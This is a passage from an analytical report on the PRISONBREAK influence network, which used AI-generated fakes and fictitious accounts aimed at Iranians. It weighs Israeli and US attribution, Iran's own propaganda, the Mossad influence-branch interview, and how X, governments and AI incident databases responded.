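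Grok's mistake looks like a familiar one, since chatbots sometimes answer a question they were supposed to translate. The answer is bland, but it describes Israel favourably, and a company could train a model to do that. Johnstone reports no comparison with other countries, but someone could test this by asking Grok the same Spanish question about Iran, Palestine and a few uncontroversial countries. If Grok described them all as resilient and vibrant, the case would show only that it answered a question instead of translating it.

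Grok has made more serious errors about the war. *AI on the frontlines*, from the European Broadcasting Union's Spotlight, describes how Grok wrongly told users that a recent image was old and for hours kept calling media reports about the image a hoax. Those errors confused people more than a flattering sentence about Israel did, though again nobody has shown that anyone intended them.

### What PRISONBREAK would have added

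Citizen Lab's report was almost seven months old when Johnstone wrote, and it would have given her a much better example. Running more than 50 false identities, forging BBC bulletins and posting a deepfake during an air raid are all plainly deliberate. She would have had to say that Israel's responsibility was likely but not proven, but the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence connecting a Canva error to the "imperial machine".

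PRISONBREAK also fits a claim in a later article by Johnstone, which Activist Post republished as *Warmongers Keep Generating AI Atrocity Propaganda About Iran*. It opens by arguing that generative AI is ideal for making "realistic-looking video footage of events which never transpired". The Evin clip comes close, since the strike was real but nobody had filmed that explosion. Maral's video differs because its makers say openly that they used AI to create the face, and the dispute is about whether the woman exists and is telling the truth.

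The network gives much less support to Assange's prediction. It required no long-range planning by a superior intelligence, and it reached few real users. The one clip that fooled large newsrooms did so largely because the event it depicted was real.

### The Iranian side

Johnstone does not mention Iranian propaganda. A writer is entitled to concentrate on her own side, and Iran already had plenty of critics. Tuquero quotes one of them, Trump, who said in March that Iran was "a country based on disinformation".

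The omission still matters. Johnstone argues that AI produces propaganda for the United States and Israel because American billionaires own it, and Iran's use of the same products is a problem for that theory. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities said that about 170 people died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. That day, Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's schoolbag covered in blood. According to EBU Spotlight, Google's detection tool showed that the picture had been made with Google's AI. American ownership of the company did not prevent whoever made the picture from using its product for anti-American propaganda.

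Iran has covert accounts as well. In March 2026, Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which first spotted PRISONBREAK, identified about 60 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky and linked them to the Revolutionary Guards. Their operators posed as Latina women from Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile, or as people from the British Isles, and built up followings with posts on immigration and Scottish independence. After 28 February the accounts switched to supporting the Iranian government, according to Tuquero. PRISONBREAK used a similar number of accounts and the same method of inventing citizens who talk to a foreign public about its own grievances.

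Iran's open propaganda reached far more people than either network. Gateway Journalism Review cites an estimate by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, that about 150 official Iranian accounts drew some 900 million views in the first 50 days of the war. Views are a poor measure of influence, and some came from people who watched to laugh. Still, Johnstone's three examples alone would have given a reader the wrong idea of who was using AI in this war and how well.

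### "Until proven otherwise"

Citing Generative AI for Good, Johnstone writes that any Israeli company that makes AI videos of anonymous Iranian women describing sexual abuse should "obviously be considered a deceitful propaganda operation until proven otherwise".

Part of this is sensible. A newspaper should not report Maral's account as established fact when the company's founder wants to help Israel's image, Israel was at war with the accused country, and viewers cannot check the story. But an unverified account may still be true. Johnstone's rule treats it as false, and if Maral exists, that means telling a rape survivor that she was made up.

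*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), by Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot, who founded the digital rights organisation De|Center, is about the harm that such charges do. It came out on 30 July and discusses neither Johnstone nor Generative AI for Good. Alimardani and Rigot build on the "liar's dividend", an idea from 2018 that once people know convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake. They argue that this has become routine in war and that every side now does it.

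Their main example is again Minab. Days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some accounts belonging to Iranians abroad who oppose the government immediately called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic. The fake schoolbag had added to the doubt. Alimardani told Tuquero that the government had "illustrated real deaths with fabricated imagery" and so helped people who denied the bombing.

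A second case concerns Saeed Ismail, a young man from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Gizmodo reported that Bluesky users decided he was AI-generated because his blanket had misspelled English words woven into it, including "pealistic" and "spfcation". Cheap textiles often carry garbled English. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but still had to spend hours insisting that he was real.

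Johnstone could answer that her rule does not apply to either of them, because the graves and the blanket were in ordinary photographs, while Generative AI for Good admits that its faces are artificial. That distinction is fair, but her rule also depends on who is speaking and whether anyone can check the claim. Iran's foreign minister serves a government that is at war and has a long record of lying about deaths, and foreigners could not easily go to Minab and count the graves. A reader who presumed deceit for those reasons would have wrongly dismissed the photograph.

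Another difficulty is that the standard of "until proven otherwise" might never be met. Maral could refute the charge by showing her face, but then the people she accuses could find her. Evidence from the January crackdown is scarce for the same reason. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had footage of the protests, and some witnesses photographed only the blood on the pavement because raising the phone higher might have given them away.

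Alimardani and Rigot are less convincing on the scale of the problem. They write that a fake doesn't have to survive verification, because it only has to create "an interval of doubt". That is plausible, but they support it with individual stories and don't measure how many people such doubts affect or how long the doubts last.

There is better evidence that governments exploit other people's fakes. Earlier in 2026 the broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video that supposedly showed political prisoners on their way to a Revolutionary Guards base to serve as human shields. According to Alimardani, Iran's judiciary identified the fake in a formal statement and used it to dismiss reports about the treatment of prisoners in general.

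Alimardani's criticism of Trump's collage also applies to Generative AI for Good. "The damage is that real human rights cases, propagandized this way, look fabricated," Alimardani wrote, and the same could happen to Maral's. Journalists have long hidden witnesses by filming them in silhouette, which viewers can see is a disguise. The company instead used a realistic face, which encourages viewers to believe they are looking at the speaker. Some will feel cheated when they learn otherwise, making Maral's story easier to reject even if it is true.

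Alimardani and Rigot want better protection for people who record abuses, including apps that encrypt evidence and archives that keep copies in several places. They also want cameras and editing software to attach a record of each image's origin and edits. These measures would help with a photograph of graves but would do little in Maral's case. The record would show that AI made her face, which the company already says, but not whether there is a woman behind it.

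Finding that out requires someone both sides might trust. A UN investigator or an established human rights group could interview Maral in private, compare her account with others from the same period and publish a conclusion without naming her. Iranian groups already do careful work of this kind. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, for example, has compiled a 1,350-page record of the January crackdown that lists victims by name. The company could request such a review of its testimonies, but neither its supporters nor its critics seem to have suggested one.

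## May 2026: a Mossad officer describes a network of fake accounts

On 28 May 2026 the newspaper Israel Hayom published *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026), an interview with "O.", who had founded the Mossad's influence branch and run it until about three months earlier. The article reports that the agency operates fictitious social media accounts to undermine the Iranian government. It is the clearest public account of an Israeli state agency using the kind of methods Citizen Lab had described. But it does not mention PRISONBREAK, Citizen Lab or the fake Evin video, and it does not quote O. on the fake accounts.

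### The influence branch

David Barnea became head of the Mossad in 2021 and set up the branch that year as part of a reorganisation. Until then the agency had only a smaller unit for psychological warfare, which mainly targeted individuals. O., who is 51, had spent most of his career recruiting and running agents abroad. He began by meeting advertisers, journalists and political campaigners, then created a department to study Iranian opinion through social media and polls inside the country. The branch's mandate covered only Iran and Lebanon.

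One early operation used a photograph of Rostam Ghasemi, an Iranian minister and former Revolutionary Guards commander, embracing a woman who was not his wife and wore no hijab. According to Ilnai, the Mossad had held the picture since 2011 and leaked it in November 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death. Iran International published it, and Ghasemi resigned within days. O. said such leaks are much cheaper and simpler than assassinations.

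O. recalls that when he started, "it was forbidden in the Mossad to say the two words 'regime change'", and that he had to win his colleagues over. A Ynet profile of Barnea from about the same time credits Barnea instead, reporting that he created the branch to bring down the regime. Ynet also reports that Netanyahu approved the branch's creation in late 2021, but he was out of office then. He may have approved an expansion after he returned at the end of 2022.

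### What O. said himself

The article mixes O.'s statements with those of unnamed sources and with Ilnai's own reporting:

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| The branch released photographs of agents inside Iran in June 2025 | O. |
| The Mossad has caused the dismissal of several senior Iranian officials | O. |
| The Mossad runs a "poison machine" of fictitious accounts | Ilnai, with a joke from an unnamed source |
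| The Mossad created online influencers with AI | Ilnai, followed by a general remark from O. |
| Regime change was not a Mossad objective in the Twelve-Day War | Ilnai, supported by an unnamed source |
| The Mossad had no connection with the start of the December 2025 protests | An unnamed source |

Israelis often use "poison machine" for organised political abuse online, which explains the source's joke that "every politician would want a poison machine like this." Ilnai presumably learned about the accounts from people in or close to the agency, but the sentence describing the accounts is not an on-the-record admission by O. or anyone else. It also contains no account names, numbers, platforms or sample posts, so nobody can compare the network with Citizen Lab's list of 53 accounts.

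O. comes closer to confirming the AI influencers. Ilnai writes that the branch built ties with real influencers, some of them in Iran, and that the Mossad created others with AI. O. then says, "All of this kept intensifying", because the branch expected a military move to give it another push. He seems to accept the description, though Ilnai doesn't show what he was responding to.

PRISONBREAK's fake personas mostly posed as ordinary Iranians. "Sarina", the openly artificial presenter of @TelAviv_Tehran, which Citizen Lab linked to the network with medium confidence, is closer to an AI influencer. But the account opened in May 2025, and Ilnai dates the work with influencers to the months after June.

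### The photographs of 13 June 2025

In the first hours of Israel's attack on 13 June 2025, the media received blurred pictures of Mossad agents in Iran with missile systems. Israeli journalists took them for publicity. "My branch distributed those photos," O. told Ilnai. He said that Iranians stay off the streets because they believe the state knows everything, and that the pictures were meant to weaken that belief.

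PRISONBREAK's accounts were posting scenes of chaos in Iran the same day, which also suggested a government losing control. But the Mossad's pictures seem to have been genuine, although Ynet reports that the people Israeli television presented as Mossad personnel in footage released that day were Iranian agents trained in Israel. The Mossad also wanted viewers to know that it was there, while PRISONBREAK's operators hid who they were.

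During the 2026 war, the Mossad also used Persian-language X and Telegram accounts carrying its name and seal to urge Iranians to protest and defect, according to The Intercept (2026). These open accounts are not evidence that it avoided covert ones, since an agency can run both.

### Do the dates fit?

Ilnai describes the fake accounts as preparation for the 2026 war. In a follow-up on 11 June, *Mossad's Iran regime-change gamble reaches its moment of truth*, Ilnai (2026) dated the Mossad's influence infrastructure, including the "poison machine", to the months before that war. PRISONBREAK had become active in January 2025, more than a year before the war.

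An earlier Israeli investigation, published by Nahum Barnea and Ronen Bergman in Yedioth Ahronoth on 25 April 2026, puts the machine's origins further back. An abridged English translation appears in pvewood (2026), *The Decisive Victory That Never Was*. In that version, Israel began building its "poison machine" four years earlier (roughly spring 2022), and it reached "operational maturity" two and a half years earlier (roughly October 2023).

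If these dates are right, the machine was ready before PRISONBREAK started posting, and PRISONBREAK's accounts date from the year the machine was being completed. The dates suggest a link but match only loosely. They don't explain why the accounts stayed almost silent until January 2025, although an operator might keep accounts in reserve because older ones look more credible. The wording also comes from an edited translation on a blog whose author asserts, without evidence, that the Mossad and the CIA instigated the January 2026 protests.

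The Israel Hayom and Yedioth accounts may both be right. Ilnai writes that the branch "accelerated" its building work after June 2025, which implies that some of the work was done earlier. PRISONBREAK also continued into this period, as Fittarelli and colleagues found it still active when they published in October.

The network's calls for revolution in June 2025 don't necessarily conflict with the claim that regime change was not a Mossad objective at the time. Ilnai's source was describing what the agency meant to achieve in that war, which was to hit nuclear sites and missiles. A branch set up to turn Iranians against their rulers could have encouraged revolt without anyone expecting the government to fall. Ilnai also writes that the regime-change "gamble" was "already expressed" in the Twelve-Day War, and gives the photographs as the example.

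Other reporting also suggests the idea was older than the war. In an article from the summer of 2026, Ynet describes an effort that "had been developing for years". It reports that Aharon Haliva, then head of Military Intelligence, was among the commanders who dismissed some of the proposals, including the Mossad's, as pretentious and hollow. Haliva left that post in August 2024, five months before PRISONBREAK became active. The dates are therefore a weak reason to rule out the Mossad.

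### What the interview adds to the attribution

Citizen Lab's case for Israel rested mainly on timing, and the best-documented Israeli precedents were private firms. The Israel Hayom article describes an Israeli state agency with a branch dedicated to influencing Iranians, which reportedly used fictitious accounts and AI-made personas. This makes the Israeli hypothesis only somewhat more likely, because few people doubted that Israel was capable of such an operation, and the article doesn't link the agency to any particular PRISONBREAK account.

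At least three arrangements fit the evidence. The influence branch may have run PRISONBREAK itself. It may have hired a contractor, which is plausible because Ynet's profile mentions outside experts in creative work and marketing. Or the network may have belonged to another Israeli body or its contractor. Israel clearly had more than one channel for this kind of work, since the Pahlavi campaign's money came through a private entity with state support. One of Ilnai's sources says the Mossad had been "working to influence young audiences and Pahlavi supporters", so the agency may have had a part in that campaign too, but the source doesn't say so.

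The quality of PRISONBREAK is hard to reconcile with the praise for the branch. Barnea reportedly called the branch's capabilities an "unconventional weapon", but PRISONBREAK's most elaborate video, the fake "Baraye", had visible AI errors and few viewers. The network may have been a minor or separate project, or Barnea and the sources may have exaggerated.

The nearest thing to a denial is in Ynet's profile, where a person familiar with the branch said that it "tries to adhere to truth", unlike Russian campaigns that include outright fakes. If that were accurate, forged BBC bulletins and a deepfake of an air strike would be out of character. But the claim is hard to believe because the branch reportedly invents people, which deceives readers about who is posting even when the news is accurate.

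None of this rules out the United States, whose responsibility Citizen Lab rated "medium-high". Former Israeli officials quoted in SpyTalk's *Israelis Offer New Details on Joint Regime-Change Strategy* describe the CIA as a full partner in the later plan, which included influence operations by both agencies. They had an obvious motive to share the blame for a failed plan, and they say the planning began after the Twelve-Day War, when PRISONBREAK had already launched. Their account suggests that the two agencies could work together on such operations, but it is weaker evidence that they did so in January 2025.

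### Why the Mossad might want to talk

The interview appeared days before Barnea left office, while the agency was under heavy criticism. According to Middle East Eye, The New York Times had reported that Barnea told Netanyahu before the 2026 war that the Mossad could galvanise the Iranian opposition. Iranians did not rise up during the war, and the government survived. O. still called the war "a very great success" as a stage towards the regime's fall. He had founded the branch, so his own reputation was also at stake.

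The interview may also have been an influence operation. O. says that many of the branch's operations "were intended to show penetrations", to convince Iranians that their government is neither all-knowing nor secure. A published report that the Mossad gets ministers sacked and may have planted stories in the Iranian press has the same effect, so the Mossad would benefit if readers in Tehran overestimated what it can do.

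Still, acknowledging fake accounts helps the Iranian authorities discredit genuine critics, which the branch presumably wants to avoid. So it is reasonable to believe the accounts exist but to doubt the claims about their power.

### How other outlets retold it

The Indian magazine The Week made the most consequential mistake. It credited the interview to Yedioth Ahronoth and attributed to the officer both the description of the fake accounts and the claim that the network had used AI to create fake influencers. Readers would have thought that a former Mossad official had confessed to all of this.

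Middle East Monitor, a London-based site, was more careful and attributed the phrase "poison machine" to an unnamed source. But its article, reposted by News Times as *Israeli outlet owned by top Trump donor reveals Mossad influence operations*, says the branch built the machine ahead of Israeli "operations" against Iran, whereas Ilnai meant only the 2026 war. Readers could wrongly conclude that Israel Hayom had dated the fake accounts to before June 2025, which would make them a better match for PRISONBREAK.

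The article also stresses that Miriam Adelson, a major donor to Trump, owns Israel Hayom, and suggests that the interview raises new questions about the protests of December 2025. Ilnai's source denied any connection with their outbreak and said they began in the bazaar, among the regime's own base, rather than among the groups the Mossad had been working on. Ynet's summer article assumes that the influence branch did all it could to help once the protests started, but cites no source for this.

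Iran International's *Mossad formed covert unit to speed Islamic Republic’s fall* leaves out the fake accounts. It mentions that the Mossad leaked damaging information through the media, but not that Iran International had published the Ghasemi photograph. Ilnai doesn't say whether Iran International knew where the photograph came from.

None of these three retellings mentions PRISONBREAK.

### Later disclosures

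Over the following weeks, Israeli officials discussed the failed attempt to topple the Iranian government at length, but mostly parts of it other than the fake accounts. In June, The Jerusalem Post published a long defence of Barnea's record, based on anonymous Mossad and army sources. It covers the plan for Kurdish forces to invade Iran but does not mention fake accounts. In July, Tamir Hayman, a former head of Military Intelligence, told the same newspaper that the plan had included Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's former president, and that most of its other operations "are not fully disclosed to the public".

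Levaton reports in *Mossad head reportedly removes 2 senior officials behind failed Iran regime-change plan* that Barnea's successor, Roman Gofman, later removed two senior officials who had helped develop the plan. They headed the intelligence directorate and the Iran division, not the influence branch.

None of these reports confirms or denies that Israel ran PRISONBREAK. That omission is poor evidence either way, because Israel's military censor reviews reporting on such matters. Both the Yedioth investigation and The Jerusalem Post's June article carry a note that the censor approved them, so an Israeli journalist who knew who ran the network might not have been free to publish it.

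## What platforms and public bodies did, October 2025 to December 2026

Citizen Lab sent X the list of confirmed PRISONBREAK accounts on 30 September 2025, two days before it published its report. Fittarelli and colleagues write that X had not answered by publication. There is no public sign that X has answered since, and no documented suspension of the accounts. No government seems to have acted on the findings either.

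### No documented takedown

X had only two days' notice, so its initial silence means little. The web version of the report, dated 14 October, says that X had not replied, and Citizen Lab has added no update since. X could have removed some or all of the accounts without telling the researchers or the public.

This was at least Citizen Lab's second warning to X that year. In April 2025, it wrote to the company about JUICYJAM, a campaign that had harassed Thai pro-democracy activists and published their private details since at least August 2020. In the letter (Citizen Lab, 2025), Citizen Lab put questions and recommendations to X and complained that the campaign had run "uninterrupted and unchallenged".

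Around 12 March 2026, X suspended a large number of accounts, many of them for inauthentic behaviour, according to Roboin's *A summary of the X account ban wave in March 2026* (2026). This general sweep might have removed any PRISONBREAK accounts that disappeared that week, so an account's absence today does not show that X acted on the report. The label X puts on suspended profiles does not include a date or a specific reason.

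Operators can also rename or close accounts themselves. "Jessica", a fake supporter of Scottish independence, went offline after X's data placed the account in Iran, according to RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State*. Either X or the operator could have closed it.

Fittarelli and colleagues mention notifying X but no other platform. Their appendix also lists three pages on other platforms: the YouTube channel that carried the fake "Baraye", the Telegram channel linked from @KarNiloufar's profile, and the Instagram account of @TelAviv_Tehran. The YouTube channel was created on 13 August 2025, the day it uploaded the song, and had 287 subscribers when the report went to press. None of these pages is documented as having been removed, and neither are the Telegram groups and the Instagram page that Haaretz described. The Telegram group for women was the most urgent case,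 because real women may have been confiding in it.

The status of @TelAviv_Tehran on X is even less certain. Citizen Lab shared the confirmed accounts with X, but had classed this one only as suspected.

### Two networks that X did act against

X acted quickly against another set of accounts in the first week of the 2026 war. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the company had found "a guy in Pakistan" who was managing 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. All 31 had been hacked, and were renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February. One was presented as the account of a journalist in northern Gaza, and had posted an AI video of an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv, made with OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2.

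These details come from Kanchwala (2026), in *X Officials Discover Pakistan-Based Operator Behind 31 'Iran War Monitor' Accounts*, which also reports that X suspended the accounts, though the posts by Bier that it quotes do not mention a suspension. The man may have renamed the accounts in reaction to the first strikes, although the renaming looks like foreknowledge of the war. The war began on 28 February, but when morning came in Tehran that day, it was still the evening of the 27th in the United States.

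The second case came from Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, which published *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) on 11 March. *From Texas to Tehran* examines fake Latina, Scottish and Irish accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The abstract gives a total of at least 62 accounts, while the breakdown in the press adds up to 61: 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. The X accounts alone had written 59,403 original posts. X has suspended most of those accounts since the study came out, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

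*Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts* (Kornick, 2026) reports the other two platforms' responses to Fox News. Bluesky confirmed that it had taken down every account on the list. Meta, which owns Instagram, said that it removes violating accounts once it knows of them, but did not say that it had removed these. It added that a third of them had been inactive during the war and that the rest had fewer than 2,000 followers combined. Kornick also asked X for comment but prints no reply.

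| | PRISONBREAK | "Iran War Monitor" | Clemson's Iranian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on X | 53 listed | 31 | 47 |
| Who found it | Clemson and Citizen Lab | X | Clemson |
| When it became public | Three months after a war | In the first week of a war | In the second week of a war |
| Main evidence about the operator | Timing of posts | X's own data, presumably | Location data that X displays |
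| Apparent aim | An uprising in Iran | Money | Support for Iran's government |
| X's response | Unknown | Suspension, according to Kanchwala | Suspension of most accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post |

Nobody has documented what happened to the 53 accounts, so the comparison can't show that X punishes Iranian operations and tolerates Israeli ones. Even if all the accounts stayed online, favouritism would not be the only possible explanation.

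One factor is legal risk. The United States sanctions the Revolutionary Guards and many Iranian officials, and X had already been criticized for selling some of them its premium service, which includes a blue checkmark. After Wired sent X five such accounts, the company removed the checkmarks from four, and days later 16 accounts in all had lost theirs, according to the Tech Transparency Project, the watchdog that found them. Engadget's *X could be breaching US sanctions on Iran, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that an account in Khamenei's name lost its checkmark within hours of a journalist's question in March. X commented on neither story. Losing a checkmark is much milder than suspension, but these cases suggest that X reacts when press attention and sanctions coincide. PRISONBREAK had little English-language coverage, and no sanctions applied to its suspected operator.

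The uncertainty over who ran PRISONBREAK is a weaker excuse. X's authenticity policies prohibit artificially inflating engagement, whichever government is behind it. Citizen Lab had high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated, and X could have checked this against its own records without deciding whether Israel or the United States was responsible. It apparently needed only days in the Pakistani case. If X did examine the 53 accounts and leave them up, that would be hard to defend.

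Two Iran-related cases and one unknown outcome are far too few to test X for bias. A fair test would need several Israeli-linked networks and several Iranian ones, reported to X with similar evidence at similar times, and a dated record of X's response to each.

### X's rule on AI-made war video

On 3 March 2026 Bier announced that users who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that they were made with AI "will be suspended from Creator Revenue Sharing for 90 days". X uses this programme to pay users for the engagement their posts attract. Users who broke the rule again would be permanently excluded. X would identify the videos from Community Notes, or from metadata and other signals that AI tools leave in a file.

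404 Media (2026) noted that the rule does not stop anyone from sharing the videos. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* describes it as X's first requirement to disclose AI content. Kanchwala presents the Pakistani network as the reason for the change, and Bier wrote of "eliminating the incentive to do this". Nothing suggests that PRISONBREAK influenced the rule.

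The rule would have covered the fake Evin strike video, which was an undisclosed AI video of an armed conflict. But the penalty would probably have cost the operators nothing. They wanted an uprising in Iran rather than a share of X's revenue. There is no sign that any PRISONBREAK account belonged to the revenue programme, and accounts whose posts usually drew so few views are unlikely to have earned much.

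Most of the network's other output would not have been covered at all. The balcony clips used recycled footage and dubbed sound, the BBC article was a screenshot, and the fake "Baraye" and the videos about water shortages did not depict armed conflict.

Enforcement is also patchy. Brookings (2026), the Washington think tank, notes that anyone can strip the metadata from a file and that X displays a Community Note only when enough raters with differing views find it helpful, which is rare. In X's public data, it found more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI in the first weeks of the war. Such notes made up 7–8% of all notes over the previous two months, against 1.5% around the US election of 2024. Over the same period, the share of notes that raters found helpful fell. The count may include some notes unrelated to AI imagery, because the search terms included "bot" and "palm" (a Google language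 model), but the rise is large enough that this hardly matters.

X's existing ban on artificial engagement suited PRISONBREAK much better than the new rule did. The ban covered the operation's accounts whether or not a given video was made with AI, and X could enforce it by removing those accounts.

### Governments

No inquiry, sanction or regulation appears to cite PRISONBREAK. The documents of Canada's parliamentary committees and the European Parliament contain no known reference to it. It is less certain that it never came up in Israel's Knesset or the US Congress, where a passing mention in a hearing could easily have gone unreported.

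Citizen Lab, which exposed PRISONBREAK, is in Toronto, but Canada's political debate about foreign interference concerns interference in Canada. The Grind, a Canadian magazine, covered a report in which the advocacy group CJPME accused Israel of interfering in Canada. The public safety ministry suggested asking the parliamentary committee that oversees national security. That committee's 2024 report on interference does not mention Israel, though CJPME speculates that Israel could be one of three countries whose names are blacked out in the published version. The committee's report came out before Citizen Lab exposed PRISONBREAK, and an operation aimed at people in Tehran would have been outside its subject.

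The European Union took the largest enforcement action of the period, which targeted Iran. Europol, the EU's police agency, announced in May 2026 that it had acted against more than 14,200 posts, accounts and links connected with the Revolutionary Guards. Authorities from 19 countries took part, including the United States but not Israel or Canada (Kamiar, 2026, *Europol disrupts thousands of IRGC online accounts across 19 countries*). The Guards' main X account, with more than 150,000 followers, became unavailable in the EU. The total includes individual posts and links, so headlines about "thousands of accounts" are overstated.

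Europol's legal basis was the EU's designation of the Guards as a terrorist organisation on 19 February, under a Council decision identified in The Brussels Times' *EU probe targets Iran’s Revolutionary Guard propaganda ecosystem* (2026). The operation had started six days earlier, so the designation cannot account for all of it. No comparable designation applies to an Israeli state body, so the same operation could not have covered PRISONBREAK even if Europol had accepted Citizen Lab's report in full.

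Coverage can make these events look more connected than they are. In *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2026) describe Clemson's study and Europol's operation as parts of a wider crackdown. They write that the two happened "in parallel", and do not report that Europol used Clemson's list or removed the accounts on it.

Israeli influence companies also attracted official attention in 2026, in cases with no known connection to PRISONBREAK. In June, France's agency against digital interference linked one company to campaigns in Europe, Africa and the United States, according to Press TV's *Israeli firm linked to digital interference campaigns across several countries* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state television and had an interest in publicising the finding. In September, Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations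 for Hire* (2026) described an Israeli company that had trained government employees in Angola and helped them launch an influence operation under supervision.

Israeli authorities also acted against fake accounts. In October 2026 the police had X accounts removed for attempting to influence Israel's election, and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, announced a similar step, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election*. France and Israel were both responding to manipulation that affected their own publics or their neighbours'. PRISONBREAK's audience was in Iran, whose government was unlikely to get X to cooperate and was itself running fake accounts.

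The BBC, whose name the operators had forged, did respond to Citizen Lab. A spokesperson confirmed that the items were fake and urged people to "check links and URLs". This advice is generally sound, but it would not have exposed a screenshot of an article that the BBC had supposedly deleted.

### The two incident databases

The only steps the findings demonstrably prompted were entries in two catalogues of AI harms. The catalogues' operators cannot order X to remove an account, demand its records or fine anyone, and an entry doesn't mean they investigated the case themselves.

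The AI Incident Database filed PRISONBREAK as Incident 1221 and dated it 23 June 2025, the day of the Evin strike. According to an editor's note, that date marks the earliest reported use of AI content to influence events as they happened. The entry lists an unidentified Israeli government body and an unidentified contractor among those who allegedly deployed the technology. Someone who filters the database by organisation could mistake these allegations for established facts.

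Its rating of "medium confidence" for Israeli involvement understates the case against Israel. Its list of those harmed includes the Iranian diaspora and "national security and intelligence stakeholders" but, oddly, not the three singers whose faces the operators used.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Its entry on PRISONBREAK merges the operation with the Pahlavi campaign.

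The OECD entry classifies the case as an "incident", in which harm has happened, rather than a "hazard", in which harm is only plausible. The stated reason is that the campaign's harm to Iran's "social fabric and political stability" is "realized and ongoing". But neither investigation measured any such effect, and Citizen Lab found that few real users responded. A fake video had misled several large newsrooms, which was a good reason to call the case an incident, but the entry doesn't give that reason.

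A machine wrote the paragraph in the entry, and a disclaimer on the page says that the contents do not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, which include Israel, Canada and the United States. Citing the entry as an OECD finding that Israel funded PRISONBREAK would attribute to those governments a conclusion that none of them has endorsed.

### What researchers could not see

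X holds records that could connect fake accounts with the people behind them. It has each account's full email address and the IP addresses users log in from, and it would have payment details if anyone paid to promote a post. Outside researchers can see only small parts of these records, such as the masked email domain that many of the accounts shared. With the complete domain, Fittarelli and colleagues could have looked up who registered it and searched for other sites and accounts that used it.

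Without such records, the researchers had to infer the operator mainly from timing. Full records would have given investigators a specific company or network to look into. They still might not have shown who was behind the operation, since a careful operator hides its location and a contractor's login would identify the contractor rather than the client.

On 21 November 2025, seven weeks too late for the report, X began to introduce "About this account", a panel that shows where an account is based, when it joined and whether it has changed its name. Clemson used the panel in its Iranian study. The accounts posing as Latinas appeared to be in Europe, probably because the operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. But the panel also showed that they had connected through the "Iran Android App" or the "West Asia Android App", even though they posted from X's website, as PRISONBREAK's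 operators mostly did.

The same panel might have revealed something about PRISONBREAK if the accounts were still online in late November, but nobody seems to have published what it showed for them. A screenshot would need careful handling because the data had errors. Axios (2025) reports that X withdrew the country of registration soon after the launch, and that Bier conceded this information was "not 100% for old accounts". PRISONBREAK's accounts were two years old by then. Around the same time, Bier had to deny a rumour that the US Department of Homeland Security's account was based in Israel.

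Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns that showing such data to everyone exposes users to repression by governments abroad. An exiled Iranian dissident has more to fear from a public location label than a professional operator with a good VPN does. Giving vetted researchers confidential access instead would avoid most of that danger.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides for researchers' access to public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The Commission had opened the case in 2023, so PRISONBREAK did not cause the fine. The act would have been difficult to apply to Citizen Lab's investigation, because it covers research into risks within the EU and the network was addressing Iranians. The best argument for applying it would have been that ARD had shown the Evin video to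 viewers in Germany.
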